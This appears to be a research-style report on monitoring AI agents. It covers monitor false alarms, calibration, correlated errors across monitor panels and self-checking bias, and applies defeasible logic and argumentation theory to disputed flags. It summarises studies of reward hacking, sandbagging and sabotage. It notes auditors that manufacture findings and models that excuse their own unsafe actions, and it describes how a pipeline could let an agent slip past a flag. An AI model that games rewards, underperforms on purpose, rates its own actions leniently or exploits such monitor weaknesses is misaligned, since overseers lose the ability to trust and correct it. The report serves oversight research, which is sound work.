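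The small monitor's false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. In a larger set of runs by another agent, the monitor with the sensitive prompt flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. In nearly all of those failures, the agent had done correct work without marking it complete, so its visible score was too low. The monitor seems to have flagged ordinary work often, and slightly more often when the task had gone wrong.

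The monitor's explanations were unreliable even when its flags were correct. In a replication, it flagged all 25 runs with a new kind of manipulation and, when given only the action log, none of 25 honest runs. All 25 explanations described the agent removing orders that it had not removed. A user who contested one of these flags could therefore have refuted the explanation even though the flag was correct.

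In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The report drew on *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), in which Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests on MALT with GPT-5 and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In METR's original tests, the best monitors had caught 87% and 78%, respectively.

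With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, a monitor that raises 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches implies a prevalence of about 3.3%. If the prevalence were 1 in 1,000, the same monitor would raise roughly 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches. The frequency of reward hacking in MALT doesn't show which prevalence is more realistic, because METR selected many transcripts for their suspicious scores. METR chose the 5% limit because it could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation, but a company whose agents take millions of actions a day couldn't review false alarms at that rate.

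Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are unsuitable when catching nearly every case is very important, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Estimating prevalence doesn't require knowing which flags are right. If a monitor flags a share s of all transcripts, the prevalence is (s − f) / (r − f). With the rates above, a flagged share of 5.9% implies a prevalence of about 1%. But this estimate is fragile too, since it would roughly halve if the real false-positive rate were 5.5%.

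Flags can be very reliable where misbehaviour is common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested models on 97 tasks and found that some reached their answers without doing the work on about one run in eight, and one model did so on about half. Manual review confirmed all 14 cheating verdicts against one model and all 49 against another. In a separate test with planted answers, the paper's detector flagged 36 of 38 unsupported answers, but also 2 of 45 that the model's code had really produced. At those rates, 96% of its flags would be right if half of all runs involved misbehaviour, but only 2% would be right if 1 in 1,000 did.

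Benchmarks usually contain much more misbehaviour than real traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore avoids the F1 score, a common summary of detector performance that changes with prevalence, and reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. This makes monitors easier to compare, but it doesn't show how likely a flag is to be correct. At a false-positive rate of 10% and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, even a monitor that missed nothing would be wrong about 99% of its flags.

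High recall means little by itself, because a monitor can achieve it by flagging almost everything. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models as monitors and found that those with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Asking a monitor to quote evidence for its verdict reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms. A quotation gives the person contesting a flag something specific to answer, but it doesn't make the flag more likely to be right.

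Training can also push a model towards false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. Under simple rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or assert conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang had to include models without hidden behaviours in the training to keep false positives low.

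### Scores and probabilities

Many monitors produce a score instead of a yes or no. That score can be compared directly with the cost threshold only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 are dangerous, and likewise for other scores. A monitor can rank actions well without being calibrated. If it gave every dangerous action 0.3 and every legitimate one 0.2, it would separate them perfectly, but neither score would be the probability that the action is dangerous.

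Language models often give suspicion scores that don't match the probability of misbehaviour. In an early trial by Kezendirane, the small monitor gave a score of 0.8 in all 90 of its judgements, although only about a quarter of the runs involved manipulation. The prompts for the main studies therefore describe the score as "a rating, not a probability". METR found that monitors scoring from 0 to 10 rarely used the values in between, though GPT-5 did better than the others.

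Even a flag with a confidence score of 1.00 can be worthless as evidence. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a layered system for checking agents' actions, ran 50 legitimate actions through its strictest configuration. The system blocked 18 of them. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that labelled ordinary actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as prompt injections with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier had learned from samples of injected text, but here it was judging actions. When the system bypassed the classifier for those types of action and used a slower check that considers context, it blocked none of the 50.

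A monitor may also estimate the probability of something other than danger. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, has monitors estimate the probability that the user would want a flag. A cautious user might want one whenever there is a 10% chance of cheating, so a monitor could correctly answer 95% for a transcript that is probably innocent. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor likewise estimates the probability that a transcript should be flagged. METR sets the cut-off so that 5% of innocent runs would exceed it. This works even if the scores are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as higher scores mean more suspicion.

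To calibrate a monitor, a company can collect actions it knows to be dangerous or safe, group them by score, and replace each score with the share of its group that was dangerous. The result depends on how common dangerous actions are in the collection. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a benchmark where half the actions are dangerous, so it means odds of 9 to 1 that an action is dangerous. In traffic where 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

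For yes-or-no flags, the company can check a random sample instead of using the formula. If reviewers examine 100 flags and find 17 correct, the true share of correct flags probably lies between 11% and 26%. This is precise enough to compare with a threshold of 1.6% or 90%, provided the reviewers themselves are reliable. The sample has to cover uncontested flags, including those the agent quietly worked around. If reviewers examine only contested flags, the result applies only to those flags, and it may change whenever the company replaces the agent or the monitor.

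## What does agreement or disagreement between monitors add?

When a flag is in doubt, the pipeline can run a second monitor on the same case. A second flag makes the first more credible, and a clearance makes it less credible. The size of the change depends on whether the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

### Ways to combine monitors

A pipeline can average its monitors' suspicion scores and flag any action whose average exceeds a cut-off. The average reflects how strongly each monitor suspects the action, but it only makes sense if the monitors use their scales in similar ways. The pipeline can also count votes and block an action when enough monitors flag it, such as three of five. The strictest version blocks an action when any one monitor flags it, and the most lenient blocks it only when all of them do. The pipeline can also run a check that uses little compute on every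 action, then a careful check on whatever the first one flags.

Suppose that two monitors each have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both monitors to flag an action catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous actions and flags 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of legitimate ones. A rule that requires at least one flag catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of dangerous actions and flags 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75% of legitimate ones. If their errors coincide exactly, the second monitor adds nothing, because both rules give the same 80% and 5% as one monitor alone.

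Most pairs of monitors make partly correlated errors. Let c be the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The share of dangerous actions that both monitors miss is then 0.2² + c × 0.2 × 0.8, and the share of legitimate actions that both flag is 0.05² + c × 0.05 × 0.95.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if both flag | 64% recall, 0.25% false positives | 70% recall, 2.15% false positives | 80% recall, 5% false positives |
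| Block if either flags | 96% recall, 9.75% false positives | 90% recall, 7.85% false positives | 80% recall, 5% false positives |

Agreement between monitors is much weaker evidence of danger when their errors are correlated. If each monitor flags 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, one flag multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. Two flags multiply them by 256 if the errors are independent, but only by about 33 if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, that correlation lowers the chance that a doubly flagged action is dangerous from 72% to 25%.

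Correlation between monitors does not change how strongly a disagreement indicates danger, assuming c is the same for dangerous and legitimate actions. Correlated monitors disagree less often, but the drop is proportionally the same for both kinds of action. If one monitor flags an action and the other clears it, the odds of danger therefore rise by a factor of (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.4. The clearance weakens the flag but does not cancel it. At a prevalence of 1 in 100, the chance of danger is 14% after the first flag and 3.3% after the second monitor's clearance, which is still above the 1.6% at which holding the branch deletion was worthwhile.

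Running a cheap check and then a careful one on whatever it flags resembles requiring both to flag, since the pipeline blocks only what both catch. This saves money, but the careful check never examines what the cheap one missed. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) use fixed rules to select which actions a language model audits. They count a run as harmful after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". Auditing every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Adding the rules lowered those rates to 72.8% and 5.9%, and reduced the average number of audits per run from 8.15 to 2.33.

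The lower false-positive rate is less certain than the savings. The combination flagged four of the 68 safe runs instead of eight, and on a separate validation set the same configuration flagged 24% of safe runs. Before its rules were tuned, the combination also caught only 37% of unsafe runs in the test.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on correlated errors comes from AI judges, which are language models that grade text or answers. Researchers often summarise a panel of k judges by its number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

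effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors, c, was 0.39, so the nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have only 2.6.

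When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. When at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Dissent was therefore a useful sign that a question was hard, but unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than nine independent votes would have been. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

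Choosing judges from different companies only partly reduces their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Kohli likewise found that pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The gap was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), where judges checked labels for online shopping, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judge configurations had about 2.6 effective votes, though the panel still beat every individual judge.

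Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger dependence among leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

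But a larger effective number of votes doesn't guarantee better decisions. On the same general benchmark, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A company choosing monitors should therefore measure both the correlation between them and the accuracy of their combined verdict on its own cases.

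*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs also can't show how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose that three monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions, and any two of them both miss 4%, as they would if their errors were independent. The share that all three miss could still be anywhere from 0% to 4%. The only way to find out is to count the actions that all three miss.

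*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 monitors from nine lineages (families of models with a common origin), and panels that averaged their scores, on code that sometimes contained deliberate sabotage. It builds on work by Koran and colleagues, who found that 94.6% of varied five-monitor panels beat one call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Jha used a stricter comparison, with the best monitor in the panel. On new data, the best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best three-monitor panel selected in advance scored 0.723, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.05 and perfect detection scores 1.

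Jha's results also show why disagreement can be a poor sign of independent insight. Skilled monitors tended to agree because they detected the same real sabotage, while weak monitors disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. Pairing a monitor with an equally capable one from another lineage brought no measurable gain. The largest monitor had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now use.

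### Counting sources instead of votes

The monitors in these studies mostly judged the same material. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) gave monitors different evidence about the same action. An agent proposed to pay a supplier, and twelve monitors had to approve or reject the payment. Each monitor was one of four small models reading one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal. Any one source was enough to check the recipient, account, amount and reference.

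Zanolini calls an approval rule "safe" if it never executes a bad payment and "live" if it never blocks a good one. A rule can be safe by refusing every payment or live by approving every payment, so the difficulty is finding one that is both. The tests included conditions designed to make monitors err in either direction, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary payments.

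When several monitors reliably approved bad payments, they all read the same source, so at most four made this error together. Wrong rejections spread across sources and sometimes involved ten of the twelve monitors. A simple vote count can't handle both kinds of error. It must require at least five approvals to guard against four wrong ones, but a good payment sometimes gets only two.

Zanolini's alternative is to approve a payment if the monitors approving it have read at least two sources between them. Two approvals are enough if one monitor read the invoice and the other read the vendor record, but four are not enough if all four monitors read only the invoice. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors with better records, blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety, and a simple majority vote blocked 57.1%. Zanolini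 set the hypothesis and success criteria before running the test.

A stricter test, also fixed in advance, was whether any rule could be both safe and live under the worst conditions in the study. Zanolini reports that this set of monitors failed it. In one condition, ten monitors reliably rejected correct payments, and the two that still approved them both read the invoice. A false invoice could produce the same verdicts for a bad payment, and no rule can approve one payment and refuse the other when the verdicts are identical.

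Adding a rule engine as a thirteenth monitor solved the problem in the conditions tested. The engine compares the payment's fields with the vendor record and doesn't interpret free text, so it kept approving correct payments that the language models rejected. The approvals then came from two sources again. With the engine added, the source-counting rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 5.8%. The engine would still be wrong if the vendor record were wrong.

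In Zanolini's test, a shared source predicted which monitors would fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while a shared model family predicted almost nothing (0.01). Kim and colleagues did find family effects, but their models all answered the same questions, whereas many errors in Zanolini's test came from the material that particular monitors read. A company therefore has to consider both shared sources and shared model families as possible causes of joint failure. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that monitors are redundant only relative to an explicit list of the faults they might share.

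The payment test favours source counting because Zanolini invented the payments and gave each monitor one of three independent records. If the vendor record and the portal were both copied from the same database, they would count as one source. Many actions also don't have several records of the same fact. In the branch case, the server can show whether the branches are still in use, but only the user's messages show what the user asked for. A monitor that reads the server and one that reads the conversation may disagree without either being wrong, because the first is judging harm and the second authorisation.

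Zanolini's rule also makes a refusal weaker evidence than an approval. An approval means that monitors reading at least two sources found the payment correct, while a refusal means only that too few did. That can happen when some monitors wrongly reject a good payment or return no verdict. If a supplier disputes the refusal, "not enough approvals" would be a more accurate record than "fraud detected".

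### Monitors that share a model with the agent

Using the agent's own model to check its actions is convenient, and it can take little extra compute if the check continues the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are too lenient in this setup. They tested ten models on code changes and on actions such as handling emails. Each model rated actions both as a continuation of its own work and in a new conversation where the user presented them.

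Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier work. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just disclosed them itself.

The bias also made it harder to tell good work from bad. Khullar and colleagues found that a model rated a randomly chosen correct code change above a faulty one 99% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The ratings rose more for faulty code than for correct code.

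Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation. The effect came mainly from the action appearing in the model's own earlier output, and giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce it. The effect was usually much weaker for another model's actions. A company that tests a self-checking monitor on ready-made examples could therefore overestimate how well it will work in practice. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

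A new conversation largely avoids this bias, but the monitor and the agent may still have the same blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The study used exam questions, but a monitor could similarly accept a dangerous action if it shares the misunderstanding that led the agent to take it.

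### What a dissent should count for

If a second monitor reads the same evidence and clears a flagged action, the flag should count for less, in proportion to that monitor's accuracy. In the example with two equal monitors, the clearance divided the odds of danger by almost five. The slower stage of Anthropic's auto mode clears about 95% of the fast filter's false flags and 11% of its correct ones, according to Anthropic's published rates, so its clearance divides the odds by nearly nine. Even that may not justify releasing an action that would do great damage if the flag were right. A company can measure how much these clearances should count by investigating a sample of disagreements and counting how often the flag was right.

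A second monitor's verdict can count for much more when it rests on different evidence, provided that evidence answers the objection behind the flag. For example, the first monitor might flag an attempt to delete remote branches because it sees no sign that the user asked for this. If the second monitor has a message, missing from the first monitor's input, in which the user named those branches for deletion, the message settles the question and there is no reason to average the two verdicts. If the second monitor knows only that the branches' contents are already in the main code, its clearance shows that little would be lost but leaves open whether the user gave permission. When two sources contradict each other about the same fact and the stakes justify a hold, the pipeline should keep the hold until someone establishes which source is right.

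When both monitors use the same base model and read the same evidence, a second flag adds little to the first. Such monitors will probably disagree less often than more independent ones, and some of their disagreements may only reflect different prompts or random variation between runs. If the second monitor clears the action, that is a reason to examine the action more closely, but the company shouldn't release it unless it has measured how reliable such clearances are. Repeating the check until one run clears the action would be worse, because it gives a dangerous action several chances to pass.

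A clearance should be given even less weight if the monitor shares a base model with the agent, especially if the check takes place in the agent's own conversation. A clearance given in that conversation is close to the agent approving its own work, and it shouldn't remove a flag from a separate monitor. A flag from a monitor that shares the agent's base model shouldn't lose weight for leniency, because leniency would have made the monitor less likely to object.

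## How do defeasible logic and argumentation theory handle an overturned finding?

Error rates can show how much weight a second monitor's verdict deserves, but people who dispute a flag often give a reason, and a further reason may cancel that reason. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because new information may overturn a conclusion that was justified without it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Its appearance is good evidence that it is grey until someone learns that it is a white wall in dim light. The term entered philosophy from the study of law in 1948, and AI researchers rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s when they tried to build it into programs.

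### Rebutting and undercutting

A defeater is a reason to give up a conclusion. Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose someone has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, whom they trust, then tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony but doesn't show that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Still, once Herbert's testimony is undercut, the white swans they have seen justify the conclusion again.

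In the branch case, the flag supports the conclusion that the deletion is unauthorised. "The user asked for it" rebuts the flag because it is a reason to think the deletion is authorised. "This monitor misreads branch names" undercuts the flag because it is a reason to ignore the flag but not a reason to allow the deletion.

A rebuttal counts against every argument for the conclusion, so "the user asked for it" would also count against a second monitor's flag. An undercutter counts only against arguments that rely on the faulty step. If the second monitor reads branch names correctly, its flag still stands, and that one argument is enough to support the conclusion. If both monitors run on the same model and misread names in the same way, the undercutter defeats both flags.

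*A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) also allows attacks on an argument's premises, which it calls undermining. If the log shows that the agent ran the command in a test mode that only lists what it would delete, this undermines the flag, because the monitor's premise that the agent deleted something is false.

Under their definitions, an attack must conflict with a fallible part of the argument, such as an uncertain premise or a step that has exceptions. Some replies that sound relevant therefore don't count as attacks. For example, saying that the branches' contents are already in the main code does not attack the claim that permission was missing.

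### Deriving a conclusion from rules with exceptions

Defeasible logic, which Nute developed over several years, makes it possible to calculate which conclusions survive. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, describe a standard version with five components:

- Facts are statements beyond dispute, such as "the monitor flagged the command".
- Strict rules, written with →, have no exceptions: if the premises are certain, so is the conclusion.
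- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, give a conclusion that contrary evidence can defeat.
- Defeaters, written with ⤳, can block a conclusion but never establish one.
- The superiority relation, written with >, states which of two conflicting rules prevails.

The superiority relation has an effect only between rules with opposite conclusions, as *Representation results for defeasible logic* points out.

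A statement q is defeasibly provable, written +∂q, if it follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise, it must meet three conditions. Some rule must support q, and all of that rule's premises must be defeasibly provable. The opposite of q must not follow from the facts and strict rules. Finally, every rule for the opposite must either have a premise that is demonstrably unprovable or lose to a superior rule for q whose own premises are provable. In symbols, +∂q holds if +Δq, or if:

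1. there is a rule r in R_sd[q] such that +∂a for every a in A(r), and
2. −Δ∼q, and
3. for every rule s in R[∼q], either −∂a for some a in A(s), or there is a rule t in R_sd[q] such that t > s and +∂a for every a in A(t).

Here ∼q is the opposite of q, and A(r) is the set of premises of rule r. R_sd[q] contains the strict and defeasible rules for q, and R[∼q] contains all rules for its opposite, including defeaters. +Δ means provable from facts and strict rules alone, and −Δ means demonstrably not provable from them. −∂q means that q demonstrably has no defeasible proof, which doesn't make q false.

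The branch case needs two facts, *flagged* and *asked*, and two rules, where ¬ means "not":

- r1: flagged ⇒ ¬authorised
- r2: asked ⇒ authorised

Without a priority between the rules, neither conclusion is provable. Rule r1 supports *¬authorised* and nothing strict contradicts it, but r2 supports *authorised* and no superior rule defeats r2, so the third condition fails. The same reasoning applies to *authorised* with the rules swapped.

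If the company adds the priority r1 > r2, r1 defeats r2 and ¬authorised becomes provable. The vague request no longer helps the agent. Now suppose the user writes "delete old-login and old-search from the server". This adds the fact *named*, which the company can cover with a stronger rule:

- r3: named ⇒ authorised, with r3 > r1

*Authorised* is now provable, because r3 applies and defeats r1, the only rule against it. The new fact has overturned the earlier finding, although the flag and r1 both remain. Anthropic's soft deny has much the same structure, since a request lifts the block only if it is specific.

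Several reasons can also defeat several objections together. Suppose one monitor flags the deletion because the request was vague, and another flags it because the branches belong to a colleague. The user's specific message defeats only the first objection, and the colleague's consent defeats only the second. In the standard version of defeasible logic, the two reasons count as a team, so the deletion is authorised. In variants without this "team defeat", a single reason must defeat both objections, so the deletion stays blocked.

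Undercutting is harder to express in this logic. The company could write "the monitor misreads branch names" as a defeater, misreads ⤳ authorised, which blocks ¬authorised without proving the deletion authorised. But the defeater blocks that conclusion no matter which rule supports it, so it would also block a second monitor's accurate flag unless the company gave that flag priority. Rule r1 also stays active and still prevents r2 from proving authorised. Modgil and Prakken avoid both problems by giving each defeasible rule a name, so an argument can attack one rule without attacking the others.

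Defeasible logic needs little computation, so a pipeline could repeat the derivation whenever a new fact arrives. Antoniou and colleagues report that for rule sets without variables, like this one, the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

### Conclusions that rest on a disputed flag

A pipeline may use a disputed finding to reach further conclusions before anyone has settled it. Suppose r1 and r2 conflict without a priority, and the company also has rules for its records:

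- r4: ¬authorised ⇒ violation
- r5: ⇒ ¬violation, with r4 > r5
- r6: ¬violation ⇒ false_alarm
- r7: ⇒ ¬false_alarm, with r6 > r7

Rules r5 and r7 have no premises, so they act as defaults. The agent has a clean record unless someone proves a violation, and the monitor's flag doesn't count as a false alarm unless someone proves there was no violation.

The standard logic blocks ambiguity, so a dispute over one conclusion doesn't carry over to the conclusions that depend on it. Since ¬authorised isn't provable, r4 doesn't apply, and r5 yields ¬violation. This satisfies the premise of r6, which defeats r7 and yields *false_alarm*. The pipeline has turned an unresolved dispute into a finding that the monitor was wrong, and if the company retrains the monitor on its recorded false alarms, the training data will include this case.

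Other versions propagate ambiguity. In these, a rule can block an opposing conclusion even when its premises are only supported, meaning that a chain of reasoning would establish them if nothing conflicted with it. Rule r1 supports ¬authorised in this way, so r4 can block r5 but can't prove a violation. The pipeline can then prove neither *violation* nor ¬violation. The ambiguity carries over to the next pair of rules, so the pipeline can't decide whether to record a false alarm either.

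*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) illustrates the same difficulty with a criminal trial. Two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether the defendant was responsible. The defendant is not guilty unless someone proves responsibility, and people found innocent receive compensation. If the logic blocks ambiguity, the defendant receives compensation even though the evidence of responsibility was never refuted. If it propagates ambiguity, there is no decision on compensation.

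They solve this by specifying how strictly each premise must be proved. Compensation requires innocence to be proved under ambiguity propagation, a standard they compare to proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the decision on compensation itself uses ambiguity blocking. The defendant then gets no compensation. In the branch case, r6 would require ¬violation to be provable under propagation. It isn't, so r6 doesn't apply and r7 yields ¬false_alarm. The disputed flag therefore establishes neither a violation nor a false alarm that the monitor could learn from.

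Antoniou and colleagues suggest propagation where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, since it allows fewer conclusions. In their framework, everything provable under propagation is also provable under blocking, but not the other way round.

Drawing fewer conclusions doesn't always make a pipeline more cautious, because it must still either run or hold the command. Under the rule "¬authorised ⇒ hold", an unresolved dispute doesn't trigger a hold, so software that runs every command unless a hold is proven will delete the branches. Governatori and Maher's logic also allows premises of the form "fail q", which are satisfied when q is demonstrably unprovable. A company could therefore write "flagged, fail authorised ⇒ hold", which makes a flagged command wait whenever its authorisation is unproven, including when the arguments on both sides are equally strong.

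### Arguments that attack other arguments

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, leaves out the contents of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. For any set S of arguments from AR:

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks another argument in S or itself.
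- An argument is acceptable with respect to S if S attacks all of its attackers.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to S. Such a set can defend itself.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no larger admissible set contains it.

The grounded extension is more cautious. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to S. Applying F to the empty set gives the arguments that nothing attacks, and applying F again adds the arguments they defend. In a finite framework, repeating this step eventually adds no new arguments, and the resulting set is the grounded extension. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension.

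Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* gives an equivalent method that is easier to apply by hand. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. When several labellings satisfy these rules, the one with the most undecided arguments corresponds to the grounded extension.

The branch case has three arguments:

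- A: The deletion is unauthorised, because the monitor flagged it.
- B: The user authorised it by asking the agent to clean up old branches.
- C: The instruction did not name remote branches, so it doesn't show that the user authorised their deletion.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C is in and B is out. B was A's only attacker, so A is in. Logicians call A's recovery reinstatement. Starting from the empty set, applying F once gives {C}, applying it again gives {A, C}, and a third application adds nothing.

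Without C, nothing attacks B, so B is in and the flag is rejected. But if A also attacks B, each is in only if the other is out, which gives two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}. The grounded extension is empty because both arguments have attackers, so F adds nothing to the empty set.

| Attacks | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Flag (A) in the grounded labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks A; C attacks B | {A, C} | {A, C} | In |
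| B attacks A | {B} | {B} | Out |
| A and B attack each other | Empty | {A} and {B} | Undecided |
| A and B attack each other; C attacks B | {A, C} | {A, C} | In |

C reinstates the flag whether or not A attacks B. In Dung's own example, two speakers from warring countries each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise their own, so their arguments attack each other. One speaker then adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which justifies refusing to recognise it. Like C, this addition defeats the other speaker's argument, so the original argument of the speaker who made it stands.

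An overturned flag is reinstated when every attack on it has an answer that itself survives. An objection matters only if it attacks the flag or an argument that the flag depends on for its defence. The order of the arguments makes no difference, so an agent can't win by replying last. It also can't win by repeating a defeated objection, because the same counterargument defeats each copy.

### New permission and unstated assumptions

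If the user gives permission after the flag, for example by writing "yes, delete the remote ones too", that message adds a new argument, D, that the deletion is authorised. D attacks A under a rule that gives specific requests priority. Nothing attacks D, so D is in and A is out. But C is still in and B is still out, so the flag is overturned even though the agent's original defence still fails. A pipeline can record this by saving the labels from before and after the message.

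Critics of reinstatement include Horty, who published counterexamples to it. Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that some of these examples rely on hidden assumptions which, once stated, defeat the disputed inference. Suppose everyone on the user's team says "old branches" to mean branches on the server. It would then be wrong to reinstate the flag on the grounds that the instruction didn't say "remote". The team's usage is a further argument that attacks C. Once somebody adds this argument, C is out, B is in and the flag is overturned. If nobody adds it, the software will reinstate the flag.

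### The undecided outcome

When two equally good arguments conflict, Pollock recommends believing neither conclusion. If two equally reliable witnesses tell people in a windowless room that it is raining and that it is dry, respectively, those people should form no belief about the weather. A pipeline can similarly avoid recording a finding, but it still has to either run the command or hold it, and neither the grounded nor the preferred extensions determine which.

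It is worth recording whether a disputed flag has been defeated or is still undecided. Koons (2021) explains in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* that, in Pollock's theory, an argument's conclusion is provisionally defeated if it survives under some consistent ways of resolving the conflicts but not others, and defeated outright if some undefeated argument defeats it. A flag can be closed if an unanswered permission defeats it outright, but a provisionally defeated flag is still open, and one more fact could revive it.

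A pipeline can also be credulous, accepting any argument that is in at least one preferred extension, or sceptical, accepting only arguments that are in all of them. If A and B attack each other, a credulous pipeline can justify either holding the command or running it. If the pipeline ran every command that had a defensible argument in its favour, an agent could get past a flag by finding one objection that the flag doesn't clearly defeat.

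People can agree on a result while disagreeing about the reason. Suppose one reviewer thinks the user meant only local branches, and another thinks the user meant their own branches on the server. The two readings can't both be right, but on either one the agent had no permission to delete a colleague's remote branches. In the grounded extension, both readings are undecided, so the conclusion is undecided too. Under the sceptical approach, the conclusion stands because each preferred extension contains one of the readings, and either reading supports it.

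Caminada discusses a similar case in which a man is either Norwegian or Dutch and probably likes ice-skating either way. He argues that accepting the shared conclusion requires one of the two options to be true. The reviewers should check that one of their own two options is true before relying on their agreement, because the user may have meant every old branch on the server.

### Breaking ties with preferences

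A preference between arguments can settle a mutual attack. In Modgil and Prakken's ASPIC+ framework, a rebuttal succeeds unless the argument it attacks is strictly stronger. If the company ranks the user's request above the flag, B defeats A and not the reverse. If it ranks the flag higher, A defeats B instead. If the two are equally strong or the company hasn't ranked them, both attacks succeed and the arguments stay undecided. The one-way attack from B to A in the three-argument chain therefore already depended on the assumption that authorisation outranks a flag.

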